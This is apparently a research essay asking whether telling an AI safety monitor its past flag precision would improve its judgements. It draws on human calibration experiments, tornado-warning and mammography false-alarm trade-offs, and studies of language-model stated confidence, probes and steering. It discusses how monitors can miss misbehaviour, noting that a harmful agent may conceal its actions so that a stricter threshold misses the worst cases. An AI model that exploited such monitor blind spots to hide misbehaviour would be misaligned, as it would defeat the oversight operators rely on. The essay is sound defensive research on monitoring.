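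The lecture, by contrast, greatly improved discrimination on the hard slides but raised overconfidence on the easy ones by 7 points. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period as firmer rules than they were, so the students expected to get nearly everything right. If they are right, a monitor given a list of telltale signs may also need performance feedback.

The performance group became less overconfident mainly by avoiding the ends of the scale. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers on the second test. Students given performance feedback rarely chose either and mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. This fits an argument in Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein's *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods known to reduce overconfidence may have shown people which way to change their numbers without improving their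 sense of how much they knew.

On the hard slides, the Brier score improved from 0.29 to 0.26 with performance feedback and from 0.29 to 0.23 with the lecture. The score would not have revealed that the feedback group had become more cautious, while the lecture group had learned some art history.

### Feedback that had no effect

Even in people, performance feedback does not always change confidence. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants imagined they were lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to die by suicide. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and attendance at religious services. In most conditions, participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The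 equation was right about three quarters of the time, more often than the participants were, but they often didn't look at its prediction.

In the first experiment, some of the 114 participants learned the juror's real opinion after each of their first 120 predictions. When they then made predictions about 60 more jurors, they were about as overconfident as participants who had received no feedback. Among participants without access to the equation, overconfidence was 13 points with feedback and 15 without. Among those with access, it was 11 points with feedback and 12 without. Neither difference was significant.

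A second experiment, with 148 people, added calibration feedback. Bar graphs compared each person's average confidence with the percentage they had got right, both overall and for the jurors on whom they had disagreed with the equation. The graphs had no significant effect either. Overconfidence was 6 points with the graphs and 7 or 8 without them. Sieck and Arkes guessed that some people had dismissed the first set of jurors as unusually tricky, while others had ignored the graphs, thinking "I can't be that bad a judge".

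In their third experiment, with 75 people, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the graph, people had to state from memory their average confidence, the percentage they had got right, and how much they should raise or lower their confidence. Their overconfidence was then 6 points, compared with 10 in a group without feedback. But they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by *slope*, the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Slope was 5 points in both groups.

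Overconfidence fell because people became more accurate. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, but accuracy was 68% with the feedback and 64% without it. People who received the feedback were more accurate because they consulted the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group. When Sieck and Arkes tried the same feedback with no equation available, it lowered confidence by about 3.5 points and made no significant difference to accuracy. The feedback therefore improved accuracy only when people had a better source of evidence. A precision note might likewise help a monitor that can open further files or run a check more than one that must judge a fixed transcript, though this is speculative.

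*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the largest experiments, one with 610 people and another with 871. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and stated their confidence. People in one group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage of their answers were right. People in another group also received a score that rewarded well-judged confidence, and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group became better calibrated than a control group.

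Martin and Mandel note that the successful methods have usually involved intensive sessions with an experienced trainer, but automated training has also had some success. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that gave people automated, individual feedback on their forecasts, first of baseball games and then of whether players would go bust in a modified version of blackjack. Confidence fell relative to a control group, and in the blackjack experiment this reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. Still, the two large null results are a good reason not to count on automated feedback to lower confidence. A line in a prompt is closer to this automated feedback than to a discussion with Lichtenstein or Fischhoff.

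### Lower confidence or better judgement

When feedback reduces overconfidence, people may have learned to recognise which of their judgements are doubtful, or they may just have become less confident in all of them. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found evidence of a general drop in confidence. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and asked them to forecast the next year's figure and give the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. One of the two groups learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and neither group received feedback on the last ten.

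People tended to overestimate inflation. The feedback reduced this bias from 0.38 to 0.22 percentage points, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But the feedback also raised random error from 0.68 to 0.78 points, so the average error was 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey think the feedback made inflation seem more volatile, so people scattered their forecasts more widely to imitate it. In a second experiment, random error rose again when people received the true figure after every forecast, but not when they received summaries of how far off they had been.

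Confidence was also lower with feedback, at 48% instead of 58%, and overconfidence was 24 points instead of 33. The reduction was about the same for countries that were easy to forecast as for those that were hard. Niu and Harvey concluded that people had learned how often their forecasts were right overall, but not which forecasts were more likely to be right. People who received feedback twice in ten forecasts benefited as much as those who received it ten times. If models respond similarly, updating a precision note every day would add little to the effect of a single note.

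Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, reached a similar conclusion by accident. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours, which included six practice tests with feedback. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

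Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both tasks. The analysts were very overconfident on the ranges, and the course improved their calibration substantially. But they started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task was also unrelated to improvement on the other. The course apparently taught the analysts to be less confident, whether or not they had been overconfident. If Kelly and Mandel had used only the ranges, the course would have looked highly effective.

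The study had no control group, so something other than the course could have contributed to the changes. But practice or growing familiarity would not obviously make people less confident on a task where they were already too cautious. The content of the course is a more likely cause because, like a note about false flags, it was one-sided. It repeatedly warned about overconfidence and included little about underconfidence.

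A large forecasting tournament produced better results. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years, on questions such as whether the UN would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take an hour of training or none. The training covered statistical models, common biases, past frequencies of similar events and averaging opinions, and included a short test with feedback on accuracy.

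| Condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

People who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points, and teams and training together reduced this to 0.7. The abstract can make the effect seem smaller, because it reports overconfidence of 3% overall and 1% with teams and training.

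Training helped mainly by lowering confidence, which fell by about 1.5 points while accuracy rose by less than 1 point. Teamwork helped mainly by raising accuracy, which rose by about 2 points while confidence rose by slightly less than 1. Team members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning, which gave them evidence about the events that individual forecasters had to find for themselves.

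The tournament is weaker evidence about feedback, because everyone in it received regular Brier scores. Moore and colleagues suspect that these scores helped, but people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. As in the experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Niu and Harvey, any benefit from feedback did not keep growing as people received more of it.

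Feedback can sometimes teach people about the task itself. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, had people give ranges for the future values of various data series, some much noisier than others. People were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, mostly by learning to judge how noisy each series was and not just by making every range extremely wide. The noise was visible in the data, so people could make better use of it once they realised that it mattered. A precision note could help a monitor in the same way if the monitor's false flags came from overlooking something plainly visible in the transcripts.

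### When discrimination seemed to improve

In a 1988 study by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration, the reverse of the usual pattern. Stone and Opel argue that this was probably an artefact of the method. People in the study had to come up with their own answers to general-knowledge questions, and the analysis left out the questions they did not answer, more than a third of the total. That left few answers per person at each level of confidence. The feedback may also have made people more anxious about being judged, and so led them to use more distinct probabilities. Yaniv, Yates and Smith had pointed out in 1991 that using more distinct probabilities raises the discrimination score by itself.

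Suppose someone answers 40 questions, gets 20 right, and attaches probabilities to the answers at random. The discrimination index measures how far the share of right answers at each stated probability differs from the overall share, here 50%. If the person always states the same probability, the two shares are identical and the index is zero. If they use two probabilities, the shares will differ slightly by chance, and the index will average about 0.006. With ten probabilities, each group has only about four answers, so one group might contain four right answers and another only one, and the index will average about 0.058. That is a bigger increase than the art history lecture produced on the hard slides.

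The artefact could also have affected Stone and Opel's own results, in the opposite direction. All their students could choose from the same 11 probabilities, but those who received performance feedback largely stopped using the extremes, which may have lowered their discrimination index and hidden a small improvement. But the percentage of correct answers, which does not depend on how many probabilities people use, rose by about two points on the hard slides both with performance feedback and without any feedback. AUROC also avoids the artefact, because random ratings score 0.5 on average regardless of the number of levels.

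Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) reported another result that does not fit the usual pattern. In their experiment on forecasting stock prices, every kind of feedback improved calibration. Performance feedback also improved forecasters' "skill", as did outcome feedback in the same format as the forecasts, but simple outcome feedback did not. This may be an exception to the rule that performance feedback improves only calibration. But forecasters often use "skill" for a score that partly reflects calibration. If the paper used the word that way, better calibration alone could have raised the score.

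The second experiment by Sieck and Arkes is the most interesting exception. After every 40 jurors, the researchers asked some participants to think back over their performance and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. On later jurors, without these prompts, those participants had a slope 1 or 2 points higher than the others and a better Brier score, but they were no less overconfident.

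This is a real but small sign of better discrimination. It probably occurred because the participants consulted the equation more often, for 39% to 48% of jurors, compared with 26% to 29% among people who had not received the prompts. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the question made people look at the equation during the first block, and that they then became used to it. A prompt that asked a monitor to check particular flags against a second source might have a similar effect, but that would be a different intervention from telling the monitor its precision.

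### From confidence in an answer to flags for rare events

The experiments suggest that performance feedback sometimes improves calibration but seldom improves discrimination. Both findings are relevant to monitors, but lower confidence means something different when the events being monitored are rare.

In a two-choice task, a person who becomes less confident moves their probabilities toward 50% from both directions. If their log-odds were halved, someone who was 98% sure that a painting was from the Renaissance would become 87.5% sure, and someone who gave it a 2% chance would now give it 12.5%. If misbehaviour is rare, most transcripts should get a probability near zero, so a monitor that responded to a precision note in this way would raise those probabilities and become worse calibrated on the vast majority of its cases.

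The effect on flags would also depend entirely on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor would flag the same transcripts as before, because none of its probabilities would cross 50%. With a threshold of 90%, it would stop flagging the transcripts it had rated at 98%, and with a threshold of 10%, it would start flagging those it had rated at 2%. The monitor's operators want its probabilities to fall, and the evidence that people use fewer extreme probabilities after feedback does not show that the monitor's probabilities would fall.

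Niu and Harvey's inflation task is a closer match. People could state any probability from 0% to 100% that a forecast was right, and only about a quarter of the forecasts were, so a forecast was somewhat like a flag from a monitor with 25% precision. Feedback lowered people's confidence only from 58% to 48%, which removed less than a third of their overconfidence. If a monitor responded as weakly, its probabilities would still be much too high after reading the note, and its operators would do better to correct them with a formula.

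Most of these experiments also differ from a precision note in that they gave feedback on all of a person's answers, which could in principle reveal errors in either direction. A precision note covers only flags, so it can never reveal a miss. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued on theoretical grounds that someone who knows the outcomes of all previous events can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, the expectation holds only if the person regards the events as independent. They also doubted that training people to be calibrated was worthwhile. A single precision figure gives far less information than a record of all previous outcomes.

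The base rates differ as well. The sponsor of the geopolitical tournament avoided questions with a chance below 10% or above 90% because it considered them too easy. Much of a monitor's work involves probabilities below 10%. Learning to say 65% instead of 75% does not necessarily teach someone to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, a distinction that matters a great deal when a monitor reads thousands of transcripts.

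Niu and Harvey's review of earlier experiments found that outcome feedback tended to reduce biased confidence when the questions were closely related, such as a series of comparisons between the sizes of countries, but not when they were unrelated trivia. This suggests that feedback could help a monitor, which usually judges many similar cases. However, training often failed to transfer from one task to another. People also remember making the judgements that the feedback describes, while a language model usually receives its record only as text, so experiments that show models their own record are a better guide to how feedback affects them.

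The biggest gap concerns recall, because most of these experiments required people to answer every question. They could respond to criticism by lowering their confidence, but not by staying silent. A monitor can stay silent, as can the human warning services that have been pressed to cut false alarms.

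## What happened when human warning services cut false alarms

In 2012, tornado forecasters at the US National Weather Service began to raise fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. The service's 122 local offices issue the warnings, and federal law requires the service to report three figures each year: the share of tornadoes it detects (its recall), its false alarm ratio (one minus its precision), and its lead time (the time between a warning and the tornado). Forecasters can therefore look up their own precision, as a monitor can in a precision note, but they can also look up their recall, which the note leaves out.

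### The tornado record from 1986 to 2016

Brooks and Correia analysed 31 years of warnings in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). The official definitions of detection and lead time changed during that period, so they used the same definitions throughout and counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it touched down. The table gives their figures for selected years.

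| Year | Warning before touchdown | Warning only after touchdown | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
| 1996 | 50.8% | 8.4% | 40.8% |
| 2006 | 66.3% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2013 | 52.8% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2015 | 52.5% | 12.6% | 34.9% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

Recall rose from about a quarter to about two thirds by the early 2000s, then hardly changed for a decade. After 2011 it fell by a third in three years, and in 2016 it was still lower than in any year from 1995 to 2011. Warnings issued before the tornado also gave less notice. Their average lead time was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no trend, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

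In return, the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Brooks and Correia (2016), in *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*, found that it fell by about 6 percentage points while detection fell by about 15. Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, report a smaller drop in the ratio, from 73% in 2010–12 to 70% in 2015–17.

The service had not officially changed its warning procedures. But after tornadoes devastated parts of the southeastern states and Joplin, Missouri, in the spring of 2011, inquiries led to calls for fewer false alarms, on the theory that people who hear too many stop taking shelter. Brooks and Correia infer from the timing and pattern of the warnings that forecasters responded to those calls.

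### Why it looks like a moved threshold

Misses rose while false alarms fell, as they would under a stricter threshold for issuing warnings. If forecasters had become less skilled, or storms harder to read, one would expect both to rise.

Brooks and Correia also estimated d′, the measure of discrimination, for each year. This requires the number of threatening storms that forecasters rightly ignored. Nobody records that number, so they assumed a tenth of the storms forecasters considered would produce a tornado. On that assumption, the years before and after 2012 lie along the same line of constant d′, but forecasters used a stricter threshold in the later years. They say a different assumption would change the values but not the pattern.

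As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 storms produce 100 tornadoes, and each correct warning covers one tornado. With a recall of 65% and a false alarm ratio of 75%, forecasters give advance warning of 65 tornadoes and raise 195 false alarms. If recall falls to 50% and the false alarm ratio to 69%, they warn of 50 tornadoes and raise 111 false alarms. Precision rises from 25% to 31%, while d′ stays at about 1.2. With the smaller improvement that Schoor and colleagues report, d′ falls from 1.24 to 1.13, so discrimination may have got slightly worse. Either way, forecasters avoided only four to six false alarms for each extra tornado they missed. The change was worthwhile only if a missed tornado does less harm than four to six false alarms.

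Two comparisons support the idea that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. Tornadoes in 2012–16 were similar in strength and duration to those of the preceding four years, and the small change in strength explains less than 10% of the fall in detection. The service's severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not raised similar concern about false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012. The jump in tornado warnings issued only after touchdown is also consistent with a higher threshold, since forecasters who want more evidence will sometimes wait until the tornado is on the ground.

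At about the same time, the default length of a warning dropped from 45 to 30 minutes. A shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado arrives, so this change alone would reduce recall and lead time. But it also leaves less time for a warning to come true, which should raise the false alarm ratio. The shorter warnings can therefore explain some of the drop in recall and lead time, but probably not the drop in false alarms.

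### Whether the lost warnings mattered

In 2017 Claims Journal reported that the average lead time for tornado warnings had fallen from 15 minutes in 2011 to 9 in 2016. It quoted Russell Schneider, director of the National Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center, as saying that "almost all that drop is associated with weaker tornadoes." If so, forecasters may have been sensible to accept shorter lead times in exchange for fewer false alarms.

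Schneider's statement is probably true, but it proves less than it seems to. More than 86% of American tornadoes fall in the two weakest of the six categories, according to Schoor and colleagues, so weak tornadoes would account for most of the drop in average lead time even if lead time had fallen equally for every category. The official average also counts a tornado with no warning as a lead time of zero, so it combines missed tornadoes with late warnings. Missed tornadoes and late warnings each account for roughly half of the drop, based on Brooks and Correia's figures.

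Detection fell mainly for weak tornadoes, as Schneider's reply implies, but advance warnings came later for tornadoes of every strength. Average lead time fell from 18.8 to 15.4 minutes in the weakest category and from 18.8 to 17.1 in the fourth, which covers severe tornadoes. In Schneider's own figures, lead time for strong tornadoes was 17.5 minutes in 2008–10 and 19.5 in 2011, then fell to 15 in 2012–17.

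Even so, the lost minutes may not have led to many more deaths. Brooks and Correia cite research by Simmons and Sutter that linked longer lead times to fewer deaths only up to about 15 minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that lead time for the three strongest categories still met the official 13-minute goal. Accepting shorter lead times in exchange for fewer false alarms is therefore defensible, but nobody has shown that it was a good choice. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of the harm from misses and false alarms, and Bewley and colleagues found that the service had no official measure of whether its warnings reduced deaths or economic losses.

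Strong tornadoes are easier to detect than weak ones, so a stricter warning threshold mostly misses the less dangerous cases. The trade-off may be worse for a monitor, because an AI agent that does something seriously harmful may hide it better than one that takes a careless shortcut. A stricter threshold could then miss the worst cases first. Operators who raise a monitor's threshold should therefore check recall separately for serious misbehaviour.

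### What the tornado record cannot settle

There was no control group of forecasters who never heard the calls for fewer false alarms. Mike Smith, a senior vice president at the forecasting company AccuWeather, partly blamed the decline on the retirement of experienced meteorologists. But less experienced staff would normally raise more false alarms as well as miss more tornadoes, so retirements alone don't explain the decline well, though they could have combined with a stricter threshold. Bewley and colleagues evaluated the service for a government inspector. The people they interviewed acknowledged the decline, but the evaluators could not determine its cause. They mention the stricter threshold as an explanation from the academic literature. They also found that the service met its goal for false alarms in 9 of 12 years through 2022 but kept missing its goals for detection and lead time.

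According to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, the office in Birmingham, Alabama, cut its false alarm ratio from 83.0% to 58.3% while its recall stayed at 70.6% and its lead time fell by only nine seconds. Its forecasters had studied which storms produce tornadoes and found, for example, that rotating storms in Alabama were more likely to produce them when the cloud base was about 700 to 800 metres above the ground. Better radar also arrived in the same period.

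If the national assumption about threatening storms holds for Alabama, d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.9, far more than a change of threshold could produce. But the evidence is an office's own before-and-after count, and with 158 tornadoes in the first period and 94 in the second, recall could have changed by 10 points in either direction without being reliably detected. Still, the result resembles Stone and Opel's art history experiment, in which people discriminated better after they learned what to look for. Birmingham's forecasters had a reason to cut false alarms, but they also had new knowledge about storms, which a precision figure does not provide.

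### Radiologists who saw their own precision

Breast screening is a closer parallel to the precision note, because auditors have shown radiologists how often their suspicions were right. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) asks the woman to come back for more tests. The share of women asked back is called the *callback rate* here. Radiologists call it the "recall rate", which is easy to confuse with recall, the share of cancers they find.

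Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012) tested such feedback in a randomised trial in the United States, reported in *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall During Screening*. Radiologists took a one-hour online course, either immediately or later. The course compared their precision, recall and callback rate with those of their peers, showed how rare cancer was among their patients, and discussed how fear of lawsuits might affect their decisions. They could also set themselves goals.

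The course did not reduce callbacks. In the nine months after it, the odds of a callback were about 12% higher than expected from the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The later difference was not significant. Radiologists who had set realistic goals did no better. The main comparison covered only about 30 radiologists who had completed the course, so it could have missed a useful effect. The paper does not report what happened to cancer detection.

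Carney and colleagues contrast this with a programme at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, which combined feedback with remedies such as second opinions from another radiologist. Within a few years, its radiologists were finding more cancers without calling back more patients. The feedback may have contributed little to this improvement, because the programme was not a randomised trial and a second opinion adds evidence about the individual case, which a performance figure does not.

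Dutch audits appeared to change behaviour more. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance and provide recommendations* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 groups of radiologists who read 6.8 million mammograms between 2010 and 2019. About every three years, auditors plotted each group's precision against its callback rate and recommended changes if the group missed its targets. Callback rates moved as recommended in 17 of the 24 cases the researchers could assess. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since auditors usually intervened when a group's rate was unusual, and unusual rates tend to drift back anyway.

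Detection did not obviously fall as precision rose. Between 2013 and 2019, the typical group's precision for women who had been screened before rose from 31% to 37%, and the cancers it found rose from 6.4 to 6.8 per 1,000 women. For first screenings, precision rose from 12% to 15% and detection changed little, from 8.7 to 8.5 per 1,000. The researchers could not calculate recall because they lacked complete data on missed cancers. They also could not separate the effect of the audits from other changes.

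The auditors advised one group to call back more women because its precision was high and its callback rate had been falling. The group did so, and it found more cancers in 2019. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* describes an analysis of more than 5 million British screenings, in which units with lower callback rates tended to have more cancers emerge between screenings. An operator who follows the Dutch example would have to tell a monitor when it flags too little as well as when it flags too much.

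### Feedback in laboratory searches for rare targets

Psychologists can measure misses and false alarms exactly, because they decide which images contain a target. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell images with a target from those without (d′) did not reliably change.

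Feedback after every image increased this shift in threshold. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing come to expect that there is nothing to report. Summaries after a block of images, which are more like a precision note, had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) directly tested the effect of performance summaries, using invented figures, in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer, and some received a summary after each of the first four blocks. One group was told that it was missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Its threshold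 for reporting a cancer shifted, but its d′, a measure of how well people distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without, did not reliably change. Another group was told that it was doing better than average and performed about the same as people who got no feedback.

In a second experiment, people heard that they were making too many errors of both kinds, missing about 40% of cancers and raising false alarms on 15% to 18% of healthy images, compared with 5% for most people. False alarms then rose, misses did not reliably fall, and d′ again did not change significantly. Both kinds of error should have fallen if the feedback had improved discrimination. With 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest change in d′.

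The participants apparently gave more weight to the missed cancers than to the false alarms, which is understandable because a missed cancer sounds worse. This suggests that the same false-alarm figure could affect people differently depending on what else they are told. No group in these experiments was given information only about its false alarms, as a monitor with a precision note would be.

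## What a language model's stated confidence reflects

People who are told that most of their alarms are false can become less confident, demand more evidence or look more carefully. A language model's stated confidence is text that it generates like the rest of its output. This text depends on the prompt and the model's training as well as on the evidence, so it can change while the evidence stays the same.

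Most research on *verbalized confidence*, a probability that a model writes in words or digits, is about models' confidence in their own answers. In this research, AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A monitor's probability that a transcript contains misbehaviour is more like a forecast, so experiments with forecasting models are a closer parallel.

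### Ways to ask for a number

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a percentage in the same prompt. Researchers can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or repeat the question and average the percentages. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared such methods, along with one of their own, on three models from 2024. In their method, they show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer them.

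This greatly reduced overconfidence on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 0.485 to 0.161. But on college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% of answers right, its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.171. The method mostly lowers stated confidence, which helps only where the model would otherwise be overconfident. It also gives one confidence estimate for ten questions, so it cannot show which of them the model will get wrong.

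Asking for confidence after the model has done the work seems better for discrimination. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving, and confidence stated afterwards was generally better on both measures. The largest gain was in mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. Gains on factual recall were modest. The order may matter less in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that one forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning first. Working through a maths problem can expose a mistake, while thinking longer about the same news articles may reveal nothing new. A monitor's task probably resembles both, so it makes sense to ask for the probability after the monitor has examined the transcript.

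A model's stated confidence also depends on the persona the prompt assigns. Xu and colleagues found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, although their accuracy was similar. Telling a monitor that 9% of its past flags were correct might have a similar effect, by casting it as usually wrong. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities the model assigns internally, and that asking the model to report those probabilities does not reliably help.

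### How good the numbers were in 2026

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts the models could not look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

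Guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. It stated confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and book wording. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation.

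Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of answers right, and it had the same Brier score (0.103) as Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper names as the best calibrated. The paper's headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, so varying the confidence halved the score. By the same calculation, Gemini's varying confidence improved its score by just over a quarter, from 0.143 to 0.103. On this measure, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, although a single person is a weak basis for comparison.

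Confidence measures with similar calibration can also differ in discrimination. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers had expected calibration errors of 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement scored more than twice as high on the discrimination term of the Brier score.

Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Gemma 3 4B did so on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance.

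Good results on one task do not guarantee good results on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, tested six leading models on judging authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Operators therefore need to measure a monitor's discrimination on transcripts, even if the model has done well on quizzes.

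### The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model may have better information than its stated confidence reflects. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a small statistical model that predicts something from a language model's internal activity. On the trivia questions where Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, Cacioli's main probe reached 0.805.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined why a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activity just after it read the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted share correlated with the actual share at 0.80, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe predicted the percentage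 the model stated when asked to rate its confidence without solving the problem.

Each probe defines a direction in the space of the model's internal states and gives a higher prediction for states further along it. If stated confidence drew on the internal signal of accuracy, the two probes' directions should be similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer.

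That figure is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The stated percentage remained 96% to 99% as predictable as before, which is much stronger evidence that the two signals are largely separate. They are not completely separate, since a different way of estimating the directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26.

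With that second method, the similarity dropped to −0.63 when the prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activity before the model had written anything, so written reasoning cannot have caused the change, though the request to solve the problem may have.

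They then looked for a way to control the model's stated confidence. They added various notes to the request for a rating, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong and another telling it not to underestimate itself. For each question, they subtracted the model's average internal state when it gave low ratings from its average when it gave high ones. They averaged these differences over many questions to get a *steering vector*, which they could add to the model's activity at any strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector moved average confidence on maths problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%.

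Using the same strength for every question cannot make the stated percentages accurate, since some are too high and others too low. Miao and Ungar's final method therefore uses the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then picks the strength that should produce that percentage. On maths problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give factors of about 4, 11 and 3. They do not report AUROC.

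The size of the gap varies between models. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence on forecasting questions in three models, one of which had special training in forecasting.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
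| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In the forecasting model, the probe ranked answers no better than the stated numbers did, so it could improve only calibration. In the two GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better than the stated numbers did. Some of that advantage came from answers or probabilities that had leaked into the reasoning the probes read. Without those cases, the advantage in GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer statistically significant, but GLM-4.5-Air kept an advantage of 0.11.

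### What a prompt can move

Miao and Ungar used notes that resemble a precision note, though none reported the model's past results. The notes changed the model's stated confidence while the question stayed the same, and that confidence lay along an internal direction that had little to do with accuracy. A precision note is the same for every transcript, so it may act like a steering vector at a single strength, lowering a monitor's probabilities without using the internal signal that distinguishes bad transcripts from harmless ones.

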